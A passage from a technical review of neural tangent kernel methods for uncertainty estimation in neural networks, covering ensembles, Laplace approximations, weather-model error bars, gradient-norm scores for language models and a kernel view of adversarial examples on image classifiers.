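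The correction takes little extra computation, because a program can evaluate δ once for the whole training set and store the results. An exact posterior for the flight data would need a matrix of 3.9 terabytes, while the ensemble's memory use doesn't grow with the square of the data set's size. But computation limited how well He and colleagues could check the method. They compared it with the exact posterior on only half of the MNIST and NotMNIST test sets and, citing resource requirements, skipped the comparison for the convolutional network. The method also showed no clear benefit on CIFAR-10, which is a separate reason it might not have spread to larger models.

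### Two sources of disagreement

In a network of finite width, the kernel also varies from one random start to the next. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the two kinds of noise. Function noise comes from the different initial outputs f₀ and remains at infinite width. Kernel noise comes from the different initial gradients, which make the ensemble members generalise differently from the same labels. The variance due to kernel noise and a term from the interaction of the two both shrink as one over the width.

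The variance from kernel noise depends on the labels, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process. In a toy two-dimensional problem with 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, the variance from function noise grew with distance from the training data, while the variance from kernel noise depended mostly on the angle between a point and the training data.

Each source is easy to isolate in an actual ensemble. Subtracting each network's initial output from its predictions removes the function noise. To remove the kernel noise, Kobayashi and colleagues give all the networks the same starting parameters, subtract the shared initial output, and add the output of a different untrained network to each. They then use the variance of the predictions to detect OOD images. The table gives the AUROC for ensembles trained on the full data sets.

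| Network and training data | OOD images | Both sources | Function noise only | Kernel noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Letters | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.895 |
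| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

Function noise alone works best on MNIST but does worse than the ordinary ensemble in every row on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result may be related to He and colleagues' finding that extra function noise helped on digits but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

The largest network in either study is the WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with about 36 million parameters. Kobayashi and colleagues report that removing the function noise helps this network, but with the usual classification loss the AUROC changed by at most 0.004 on any of five OOD sets. They also highlight improvements with a p-value below 0.2, a much looser standard than the usual 0.05. The gains were larger with squared error, up to 0.017 on house numbers, although the ensemble's accuracy then fell from 89% to 78%.

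They tested the kernel theory itself on much smaller problems, such as sets of 100 images from two classes, because each member of the ensemble has its own kernel matrix to invert. They say that the amount of computation limited these experiments to small networks and data sets, and they do not claim that the theory holds for the WideResNet.

A larger check would also run into a limit of the theory. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that the variance of a real ensemble can differ from that of its linearised version by as much as the variance due to kernel noise. A more precise formula for linearised ensembles would therefore not describe real ones any better. The proof assumes that the kernel changes during training by about one over the width, which experiments support but nobody had proved.

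### One network in place of an ensemble

At infinite width the labels have no effect on the disagreement, so a network trained on something other than the real task can still be used to estimate how much an ensemble would disagree. Random network distillation, a popular way to measure how novel an input is, trains one network to imitate an untrained one on the training inputs and uses the trained network's error at a new input as the novelty score. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that at infinite width half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble. A network with 256 outputs, each imitating a different random function, gives estimates as reliable as those from 257 ensemble members. This works because the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent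 even though they share hidden layers, but they would not be if those layers learned features. With a different choice of target, the errors follow the Gaussian-process posterior instead.

An earlier method from the same group, *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025), works directly from the variance formula. It uses the fact that the second term, K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x), is itself a kernel regression prediction. A wide network whose outputs started near zero would make this prediction at x if its training targets were the kernel values K(X, x). Training that network and subtracting its prediction from K(x, x) gives the variance without inverting a matrix.

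In the toy example, we find the variance at 2 by training the linearised network on the input 1 with the answer K(1, 2) = 4. The network then predicts 8 at 2, so the variance is K(2, 2) − 8 = 0. For the variance at −1, the training answer is K(1, −1) = 0. The network then predicts 0 at −1, so the variance is K(−1, −1) − 0 = 2.

This method would need a separate network for every new input. Zanger and colleagues instead train one model g(x, c) to predict the kernel value between a training input x and any second input c, called the context. At test time they set both x and c to the new input and compute K(x, x) − g(x, x). The model multiplies a list of features of x by a list of features of c, so it can process many pairs at once. The contexts need no labels and can be training images, altered copies of them, or images from the setting where the network will be used.

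The method only approximates the formula. The model has to generalise to contexts it never saw in training, and learning about one context interferes with what it has learned about others. The derivation also assumes He and colleagues' correction, so even in theory the result is not the variance of an ordinary ensemble. To save computation, the method takes the training answers from the last-layer kernel of an untrained network, but it trains all the layers of the new model. The estimate therefore mixes two kernels and would not exactly equal the variance of a corrected ensemble either, even at infinite width.

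The method still detects OOD data well on small images. Zanger and colleagues trained a small residual network on each of four greyscale data sets (MNIST, NotMNIST, clothing and Japanese characters) and used the other three, plus distorted versions of the training images, as OOD data. The method's average AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.923 for ensembles of 3 networks, 0.940 for ensembles of 15 and 0.944 for random network distillation. Adding altered images as contexts raised it to 0.982, and adding unlabelled images from the OOD sets raised it to 0.986. They tuned every method on one of the four data sets with the others as OOD data, so the absolute numbers are probably too high.

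If a method outperforms the ensembles it is meant to approximate, it may not be approximating them very closely. Zanger and colleagues compared the variances directly, using 100 networks on a regression problem with two-dimensional inputs, and the method's and the ensemble's variance maps looked similar.

They also used the variance to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar parts of a maze in VizDoom, an environment based on the video game Doom. The agent sees images of 42 × 42 pixels and gets no other reward until it reaches a goal. Of the five methods they compared, only theirs found the goal in all ten runs at all three difficulty levels. This experiment used the method's largest data set, with up to a million stored steps, but the networks were still small, with at most 64 channels per layer.

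### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is often false for networks that learn their own features. It also matches the training of an actual network only under squared error, while most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the right class. If the target is 100% for one class, cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the class scores grows, so the scores diverge and the parameters leave the lazy regime.

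*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that a wide network stays lazy if training either penalises movement away from the starting parameters or gives every class a target above zero. With two classes and a target of 95%, for example, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 2.9, so they need not keep growing. The variance of the ensemble then has no simple formula, because the loss is no longer quadratic. However, one can still draw random initial functions and solve an equation for the function each becomes after training. The resulting distribution closely matched that of separately trained networks. He and colleagues avoid the problem by treating classification as regression, with a separate numerical target for each class, and then rescaling the outputs to get sensible probabilities.

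Even with a fixed kernel and squared error, the error bars are reliable only if the prior suits the true function. The toy network's prior contains only functions that are straight lines for positive inputs. If the true function is x² and the single training example is the input 1 with the answer 1, the network predicts 2 for the input 2, with an error bar of zero, but the right answer is 4.

The scale of the prior is also hard to check. Multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles every error bar but, without label noise, leaves every prediction the same, so prediction accuracy can't be used to find the right scale. He and colleagues found that the scale mattered in practice. When they tuned the size of the class targets relative to the prior for each method on CIFAR-10, the corrected ensembles were among the most accurate on familiar images but no better than the other methods on OOD ones. When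 they used one untuned value for all methods, the corrected ensembles were slightly less accurate than the others on familiar images but better on OOD ones.

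## Can a network that is already trained be given error bars?

He et al. add their correction before training starts, and a deep ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training as one network. Neither helps someone who has a single trained network, perhaps downloaded from the organisation that trained it. Post-hoc methods use the empirical NTK at the network's trained parameters, so their error bars depend on what the network has learned. Some use the whole kernel without writing out the matrix, and others discard most of the kernel.

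### A Gaussian around the trained parameters

According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), MacKay first applied the Laplace approximation, a classical statistical technique, to neural networks in 1992. It treats the training loss as a negative log-probability. Squared error and cross-entropy measure how improbable the labels are under the network's predictions, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. So training finds the most probable parameters given the data. *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the method applies whenever the training objective has this form.

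Around the trained parameters, the loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss with a quadratic function of the same curvature, which amounts to a Gaussian distribution over the parameters. The Gaussian is narrow in the steep directions, where the data constrain the parameters tightly, and wide in the flat ones. The linearised Laplace approximation (LLA) also replaces the network with its linearisation around the trained parameters, which usually gives better error bars.

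Write gᵢ for the gradient at training input i and s² for the prior variance of each parameter. For a network with one output, the covariance matrix S of the parameters satisfies

S⁻¹ = Λ₁g₁g₁ᵀ + … + Λₙgₙgₙᵀ + I/s²

where Λᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output at example i. The variance of the prediction at x is ∇f(x)ᵀ S ∇f(x). There is no kernel in sight yet, but a standard matrix identity turns this into

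variance at x = s² [K(x, x) − K(x, X) (K(X, X) + N)⁻¹ K(X, x)]

where N is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(s²Λᵢ). This is the Gaussian-process formula with label noise, and K is the empirical NTK at the trained parameters.

For the toy network, this calculation gives the same variances as the kernel formula did for noisy labels. With 1 as the only training input, s² equal to 1 and label noise of variance 0.1, Λ is 10. The training gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0), with squared length 2. The inverse variance of the parameters is 10 × 2 + 1 = 21 along that direction and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The gradient at 1 is the training gradient, so the variance there is 2/21, or 0.095. The gradient at −1 also has squared length 2 but is at right angles to the training gradient, so the variance there is 2.

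In a two-class classifier, Λ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An example that the network fits with 99% confidence therefore constrains the parameters about as much as a regression label with a noise variance of 100. At 50% confidence, the equivalent noise variance is 4. The choice of the prior variance s² is therefore important, because the training data may hardly reduce the error bars of a classifier that fits them very confidently unless s² is large.

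The matrix S has a row for every parameter, so for a ResNet-50 it would take up 2.5 petabytes. The kernel version has a row for every output at every training input, so it is no smaller on ImageNet. People therefore usually apply the method to the last layer only, or use a Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC), which builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices.

Other variants approximate the kernel. *NeuralEF* (2022) trains neural networks to represent the kernel's main eigenfunctions. For a ResNet-110, this took half a day with a kernel matrix of 500,000 rows, the same number as the CIFAR-10 matrix that Ameli and colleagues computed exactly. *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) introduced VaLLA, which uses a sparse Gaussian process to summarise the training set with a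 limited number of learned points.

### Retraining linear copies

Wilson and colleagues presented another approach at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their method, Neural Uncertainty Quantification by Linearized Sampling (NUQLS), draws samples from the kernel posterior by training. It works as follows:

1. Take the trained network and linearise it around its parameters.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance γ² to every parameter.
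3. Starting from there, train the linearised network on the original training data until it fits them again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise to get several copies, ten in most of the experiments.
5. Use the average of the copies' predictions at a new input as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

Suppose the toy network has been trained on the input 1 with the target 1, which it already outputs. We make a copy and add noise of 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 to its w₁, w₂, a₁ and a₂. The copy's linearised output at 1 rises to 1.4. Retraining can only move the parameters along the gradient (1, 0, 1, 0), so it subtracts 0.2 from both w₁ and a₁, which returns the output at 1 to 1 and leaves noise of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The copy now outputs 2 at the input 2, as the original network does, but 1.3 instead of 1 at −1. A retrained copy with different noise would also output 2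 at the input 2, but its output at −1 would differ.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Every step of gradient descent on a linearised network moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training gradients. Training therefore can't affect the part of the noise that is orthogonal to all of them. It removes the rest of the noise, because only one setting of the parameters in those directions fits the data. What is left changes the output at x by its inner product with ∇f(x), and the variance of that change is

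γ² [K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)]

which is γ² times the noise-free variance of the Gaussian process. The whole kernel takes part, with all its layers and outputs, but the program only runs ordinary training passes. It never builds or inverts the Gram matrix, so it also avoids the rounding errors that small eigenvalues cause. Estimating a variance from ten samples does introduce an error of its own, with a standard deviation of about 47% of the true variance.

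Each copy starts close to a solution, so it needs fewer passes through the data than the original network. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Wilson and colleagues trained the original for 200 passes and each copy for 10. The ten copies together took 100 passes, compared with 2,000 for a deep ensemble of ten networks.

### Where the proof stops

The proof requires the training gradients to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are outputs across the whole training set. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so it can meet this condition on CIFAR-10, which has 500,000 outputs, but not on ImageNet, which has 1.3 billion. LeNet5, a small convolutional network that Wilson and colleagues trained on 50,000 MNIST images, can't meet it either, because it has well under 100,000 parameters and the training set has 500,000 outputs.

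If the training gradients spanned every direction, complete training would remove all the noise, and the error bars would shrink to zero. In practice, some noise survives because training stops before it has fitted the patterns with very small eigenvalues, so the stopping point helps to determine the error bars. Consistent with this, Wilson and colleagues found that copies of LeNet5 with a higher training loss detected OOD inputs better, up to a point, although their probabilities became less accurate.

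Cross-entropy breaks a different condition of the proof, which is that the loss must have a single best output for every training example. With squared error, that output is the label itself. With cross-entropy, adding the same number to every class score leaves the loss unchanged, so many sets of scores are equally good. When the target is 100% for one class, the scores also diverge, so gradient descent never converges and the formula for the variance doesn't follow. Wilson and colleagues stop training early in such cases and rely on experiments to show that the spread is still informative.

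The loss also affects how easily one can set the scale. In regression, the error bars are proportional to γ, so Wilson and colleagues train the copies once with a small γ and then multiply the spread by the factor that best matches the errors on held-out data. This sets the scale of the prior, which can't be determined from predictions alone. Rescaling doesn't work for classification, because probabilities don't change in proportion to the noise. For classification, they suggest choosing the largest γ that keeps the copies' training loss below the original network's. They used values from 0.01 to 1.

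### How well the copies work

On a one-dimensional regression problem with 20 training points, NUQLS and LLA both gave error bars that contained the true curve. The corrected ensembles of He and colleagues gave very small error bars, probably because the infinite-width kernel described the network poorly. On six of nine standard regression data sets, NUQLS had the lowest calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy) or tied for it, and it was within 0.001 of the lowest on the other three. It was also far faster than deep ensembles, taking 1.4 seconds instead of 1,015 on a protein data set.

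The ensembles nevertheless assigned higher probability to the right answers on six of the nine data sets. The comparison slightly favours them, since each of their networks also learned to predict how noisy each label was.

For classification with LeNet5, the next table gives the AUROC for OOD detection and the running time in seconds. The OOD score is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | MNIST, AUROC | Time | Fashion-MNIST, AUROC | Time |
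|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network alone | 0.888 | 257 | 0.840 | 158 |
| NUQLS | 0.930 | 106 | 0.904 | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.932 | 2,845 | 0.876 | 1,587 |
| LLA, last layer with KFAC | 0.888 | 45 | 0.841 | 26 |
| VaLLA | 0.889 | 1,583 | 0.841 | 1,583 |

NUQLS matched the ensemble on MNIST, where its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.026 over five runs, and clearly beat it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Its times presumably exclude training the original network. With that training included, NUQLS took 363 seconds on MNIST, about an eighth of the ensemble's time. The two versions of LLA hardly improved on the original network. The network used can't satisfy the proof's conditions, and the proof doesn't cover the loss, so NUQLS's results support the procedure more than the theory behind it.

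The largest network in these tests was the ResNet-50. Wilson and colleagues measured how much the probability of the predicted class varied between the copies. On CIFAR-100, the median variance was 0.00000001 for images that the network classified correctly, 0.211 for those it got wrong and 0.214 for OOD images. The corresponding medians for the ensemble were 0.0009, 0.062 and 0.067. The variance of a probability can hardly exceed 0.25, so on a typical misclassified image some copies gave the predicted class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0.

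By this measure, NUQLS separates reliable from unreliable predictions better than the ensemble, though medians don't show how much the groups overlap. NUQLS also gives mistakes and unfamiliar images about the same variance, so its variance can't be used to distinguish them. On CIFAR-10, Wilson and colleagues also used the test images for validation, which may inflate those results.

NUQLS compares less well with the better approximations to LLA. With 50 copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, its average negative log-probability for the right class was 0.236, slightly worse than the 0.228 to 0.233 of three of those methods, including VaLLA. Its clearer advantage is speed. If ten passes per copy were enough on ImageNet, as they were on CIFAR-100, ten copies of a ResNet-50 would take about as much computation as training the original network, so computation is not an obvious reason for the experiments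 to stop at CIFAR-100.

### A second network that learns the kernel

In *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel*, Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce the first network's NTK. For each image, the surrogate outputs 100 features per class, and the inner products of two images' features should equal their NTK values. LLA then uses these features in place of the gradients, so the covariance matrix has 100 rows instead of one per parameter.

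The surrogate learns from kernel values, and computing these exactly would require full gradients. Ortega and colleagues instead draw a random direction v, with an entry of +1 or −1 for every parameter, and calculate how fast the outputs at two images change along it. The product of the two rates equals the kernel value on average. In the toy network, the rates at the inputs 1 and 2 are v₁ + v₃ and 2(v₁ + v₃), where v₁ and v₃ are the entries for w₁ and a₁. Their product is 8 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the kernel value of 4. Single estimates are very noisy, but the surrogate is trained on many of them and learns their average.

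Each training batch includes context images from another data set, so that the surrogate also learns the kernel away from the training data. In the experiment, the original network was a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the context images were MNIST digits and the OOD images were Japanese characters. With the entropy of the prediction as the score, the surrogate method had an AUROC of 0.789, barely above the original network's 0.773. LLA on the last layer reached 0.841 but raised the calibration error from 0.010 to 0.023, while the surrogate method slightly reduced it, to 0.008.

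Perhaps the gain is small because 100 features allow only 100 independent directions. A training set of tens of thousands of images covers all of them, so any image is unlikely to look unfamiliar.

Ortega and colleagues got better results by deliberately departing from the NTK. They set the surrogate's kernel value between any training image and any context image to zero. This raised the AUROC to 0.821, or from 0.784 to 0.982 when they used the entropy of the Gaussian over the class scores to detect OOD images. But MNIST digits look more like Japanese characters than like clothes, so the change in effect built in the assumption that handwriting was unfamiliar. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the context images must resemble the OOD data, which people usually don't have.

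The unbiased version is meant to keep the whole empirical NTK in compressed form. Although the method is intended for large networks, this experiment tested it on a single small network, and the surrogate had the same design as the original apart from its larger output. The experiment shows that a network can learn a usable substitute for the kernel, but provides no evidence about how well the method works with networks of other sizes.

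### Error bars for weather forecasts

Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) work with much larger models and keep much less of the kernel. In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, they add error bars to four AI weather models: FourCastNetV2, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS, the operational model of the European weather centre ECMWF. These models give a single forecast with no indication of how reliable it is. Miñoza and colleagues rule out deep ensembles because repeatedly training models with billions of parameters would take too much computation.

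Miñoza and colleagues use the last-layer kernel in the Gaussian-process formula, but they first summarise the last-layer features, which describe the whole globe. For FourCastNetV2, they take the average, spread, extremes and quartiles of each of 256 channels, which gives 1,536 numbers. For Pangu-Weather, they average each of the 69 variables in the forecast, so the kernel compares average forecasts and involves no hidden layer. Both versions therefore keep less of the NTK than the full last-layer kernel, which would use the features at every location. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* partly recovers what last-layer methods leave out by projecting the full network's tangent features onto the space of the last-layer features, which provably never lowers the variance.

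The training set doesn't appear in the formula either. The formula instead uses 100 dates from 2021, each three days before a flood, storm or other disaster. None of the four models was trained on data from that year. A weather pattern gets a wide interval if its features differ from those of the 100 dates, even if the training data contained many similar patterns. Extracting the features for all 100 dates takes 14 to 20 hours on a single chip. After that, each new error bar takes one small matrix multiplication.

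### When the variance collapses

If the features have few effective dimensions, combining the features of the 100 dates can nearly reproduce those of any input, even a very unusual one. The variance formula then subtracts nearly all of the prior variance, K(x, x). The toy network's error bar at 300 disappears for the same reason, since a single training example fixes the only direction that matters for positive inputs.

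Miñoza and colleagues call this variance collapse. They control it by keeping only the k most important components of the features. For FourCastNetV2, whose features are concentrated in a few directions, the correction removed 92% of the prior variance with 100 components but less than 15% with ten or fewer. They recommend removing less than 90% of the prior variance, a threshold based on this experiment rather than a proof. They do prove that the variance never reaches zero as long as the formula includes some observation noise.

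A collapse is easy to miss because the method's last step multiplies all the error bars for each variable by a constant, chosen so that 90% of the intervals contain the true value. Even tiny, nearly uniform error bars can reach 90% coverage if the constant is large enough. The method's 89% to 91% coverage for temperature on all four models therefore shows only that the constant was right on average.

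A more informative check is whether the intervals are wider when the forecast is worse. For AIFS, the rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.25 to 0.33, around the 0.3 that Miñoza and colleagues consider adequate. For the other models it was positive but weaker.

The results also depended on how the components were chosen. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the features vary most, while independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent ones, which can include rare but extreme patterns. ICA gave more varied intervals. Even with the best number of components for each method, the SVD intervals contained only 58% of the true values for Aurora, and the ICA intervals only 68% for Pangu-Weather. Miñoza and colleagues propose choosing between the methods by the share of the variation that lies along the top direction. They recommend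 SVD when that share is large and give FourCastNetV2's design as the example, but ICA had the better overall score on that model.

### The comparison with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can give a trained network error bars without using a kernel. It records the model's errors on held-out data and makes every later interval wide enough to cover 90% of those errors. If new cases resemble the held-out ones statistically, at least 90% of the new intervals will contain the true value, whatever the model. Wilson and colleagues regard conformal methods as the state of the art but point out that they require a lot of held-out data. In the standard version, every interval for a given variable has the same width, so a forecast for a tropical cyclone gets the same error bar as one for a calm day.

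Miñoza and colleagues report that, at about 90% coverage, the kernel's error bars were 31% to 37% narrower than conformal ones for temperature and pressure forecasts from AIFS and FourCastNetV2. For AIFS temperature forecasts a day ahead, the kernel's error bars were 1.98 kelvin, compared with 2.86 kelvin for the conformal ones.

These figures may not be comparable. The kernel's figure is a standard deviation, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. The conformal figure appears to be the 90th percentile of the errors, which is the full distance to each side. If so, intervals of the same width would look 39% narrower for the kernel. The narrowest error bars also came from SVD, which tends to give fairly uniform widths. A uniform interval can't be much narrower than the conformal one and still cover 90% of the same errors.

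The better argument for the kernel is that its intervals vary in width, which is useful if they are wider where the errors are larger, as is partly true for AIFS. But the two methods can be combined. Some conformal methods divide each error by an uncertainty estimate before taking the percentile, which gives intervals of varying width and keeps the guarantee. Miñoza and colleagues' final scaling step is already close to this, but their guarantee is weaker. If the intervals cover 90% of 100 independent cases, the true coverage is above 77.8% with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that dates from a single year are not independent.

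### The length of one gradient

A language model's training data are usually unavailable, so X is often unknown. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), removes the training data from the formula. As in LLA, the variance of a predicted probability p is approximately gᵀSg, where g is the gradient of p with respect to the parameters and S is their covariance. Grünefeld and colleagues replace S with the identity matrix, which leaves the squared length of g. They use p(1 − p) for the noise that more data couldn't remove.

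Only the kernel's diagonal value remains, computed for a probability instead of a score. With two classes, the squared length of g is [p(1 − p)]² K(x, x), where K is the kernel of the score that determines p. The first factor is about 640 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, so the result depends heavily on the model's confidence.

Grünefeld and colleagues give two main reasons for using the identity. One is that estimating S from the wrong data can be worse than not estimating it. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then estimated S several times, each time using only posts on related topics. Each estimate made the model look too certain on the topics it came from. The identity ranked the test posts more like the full estimate did, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the partial estimates. A representative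 sample of the data gave more even results across topics than the identity, so this reason applies only to people who can't get such a sample.

The other reason is that in a large network the data constrain only a small share of the directions in parameter space, so S is close to a multiple of the identity in the rest. This is true, but the gradients of familiar inputs may lie mostly in the constrained directions. In the toy network with noisy labels, training on the input 1 constrains one direction out of four, and S is exactly the identity in the other three. The squared gradient length is 2 at both 1 and −1, but the variance at 1 is 0.095. For images, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a stand-in for the missing training term to K(x, x) considerably improved far-OOD detection.

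Grünefeld and colleagues checked the approximation on small problems where they could sample from the true posterior. For classification, the rank correlation between the squared gradient length and the true variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On one problem, the correlation was high for tiny networks, dipped for medium-sized ones and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. On a nonlinear regression problem, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation. They chose this test over OOD detection because a model can be certain about an input far from its training data, as a linear classifier always is far from its decision boundary. This objection to OOD detection as a test also applies to the OOD results for NUQLS and the surrogate.

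### Right and wrong answers

They then tested whether the score could identify wrong answers from four language models with roughly one to ten billion parameters. For an answer of several tokens, they averaged the tokens' probabilities and used one backward pass to compute the gradient of that average. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. AUROC measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers.

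| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The combined score was the best on TruthfulQA, and P(True) was the best on TriviaQA. The gradient length alone was near chance on TriviaQA, at 0.52. The abstract of *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reads as if the combined score also fell to near chance there, but it barely changed between the two benchmarks. Most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from P(True), which fell from 0.69 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, presumably because a model that has learned a misconception also rates the resulting answer as correct.

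Grünefeld and colleagues explain the result on TriviaQA by suggesting that a model's parameters can be just as settled when it has learned a wrong fact as when it has learned a right one. If so, measuring how far the parameters could move would not reveal the error, even with a more exact kernel. Adding the gradient length to p(1 − p) improved the AUROC by a statistically significant 0.03 on TruthfulQA, but the improvement on TriviaQA was not significant.

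The method is 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives they tested, all of which sample several answers. But the scale of its scores differs between models. A classifier trained to predict correctness from three models' scores did no better than chance on the fourth. They conclude that the results vary too much to rely on the score for individual answers.

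## What does the kernel reveal about adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets it wrong. The classifier is often very confident in its wrong answer, so an error bar based on confidence may give no warning.

Attackers can usually change each pixel value by at most a set limit, written ε. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in several smaller steps and is usually more effective. A classifier's accuracy on attacked images is its robust accuracy.

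Such small changes work because their effects add up. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. If the output has a slope of only 0.02 with respect to each value, changing them all by 8/255 can move the output by about 1.9, almost the whole distance between the labels 1 and −1.

At the NeurIPS 2022 conference, two groups used the NTK to study why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples and how training can reduce that vulnerability. Tsilivis and Kempe worked mostly with infinite-width kernels and small networks. The other group tracked the empirical kernel of a larger network during training.

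### An attack that never sees the network

A wide network in the lazy regime makes nearly the same predictions as its kernel, so an attack on the kernel's prediction should also fool the network. Tsilivis and Kempe take the closed-form prediction fₜ(x) from the first section and apply FGSM to it. With labels y of 1 and −1, the attacked image is

x − yε sign(∇ₓfₜ(x))

where ∇ₓ is the slope with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. In the formula for fₜ(x), only the kernel values K(x, X) depend on the new image. The attacker therefore needs the training data and the architecture, but not the trained network or its weights. In principle, the attack could be ready before training begins.

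They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 ReLU units, training only the input weights. The task was to tell cars from planes, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. To stay close to the lazy regime, they used squared error, a small learning rate and the whole data set at each of 100,000 steps. They trained three networks from different random starts and repeated the experiment on MNIST.

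At matching times throughout training, the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels pointed in very similar directions for the network and the kernel. Ordinary FGSM attacks on each network and attacks using examples computed from the kernel reduced its accuracy by similar amounts at every stage, and eventually to 0%.

Networks from different random starts also had nearly the same slopes, all close to the kernel's. This helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, at least if both have the same architecture.

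The wider car-and-plane networks had about 31 million trainable weights, more than a ResNet-50. They were still limited, because they had only one hidden layer and a training procedure chosen to keep the kernel from changing. Tsilivis and Kempe say that the attack needs an in-depth study across architectures, kernels and data sets.

The attack probably fails on ordinary networks. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) generated adversarial examples for a classifier built on the empirical kernel of an untrained ResNet-18. These examples did not fool fully trained ResNet-18s. The untrained network's kernel was a poor guide to the trained network in accuracy too, since the classifier reached only 34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% when built on the kernel of a trained network.

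### Splitting a prediction into features

A popular explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help to predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. In one experiment, the researchers altered images so that a classifier assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained on them still did much better than guessing on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

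That experiment shows the features only indirectly. Tsilivis and Kempe use the kernel to write them down. Each eigenvector vᵢ of the Gram matrix, with eigenvalue λᵢ, defines a function

fᵢ(x) = K(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢ · Y) / λᵢ

and the prediction of the fully trained kernel is the sum of these functions. They treat each one as a feature and test it as a classifier. Its usefulness is the share of images on which its sign matches the label, and a useful feature is one that beats guessing. Its robustness is the share on which it would still be right after the worst change within the limit.

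They call a feature non-robust only if its robustness is zero or very close to it. This standard is lenient, since a feature that is right on 60% of images before an attack and 10% afterwards would count as robust. They also estimate robustness with FGSM, which takes a single step and may miss the most damaging change to an image.

A model with two weights shows why robustness might depend on the eigenvalue. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, u = ±1 and v = ±0.1. Each number has the same sign as the label on 75% of images, at least one does on every image, and the two are uncorrelated. The model is f = w₁u + w₂v, so its kernel between images (u, v) and (u′, v′) is uu′ + vv′. Because v is a tenth the size of u, v's eigenvalue is a hundredth of u's.

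After full training with squared error, the prediction is 0.5u + 5v. Both terms are equally useful, but the second is ten times as steep. An attacker who can change each number by 0.2 can always reverse the sign of v but never that of u. Accuracy stays at 75% for a classifier that uses only u, but drops to 0% for one that uses only v and for the complete model. For example, the attack lowers the output for an image with u = 1 and v = 0.1 from 1 to −0.1. The model needs a steep slope to use a pattern that varies little, and the attacker can exploit that slope.

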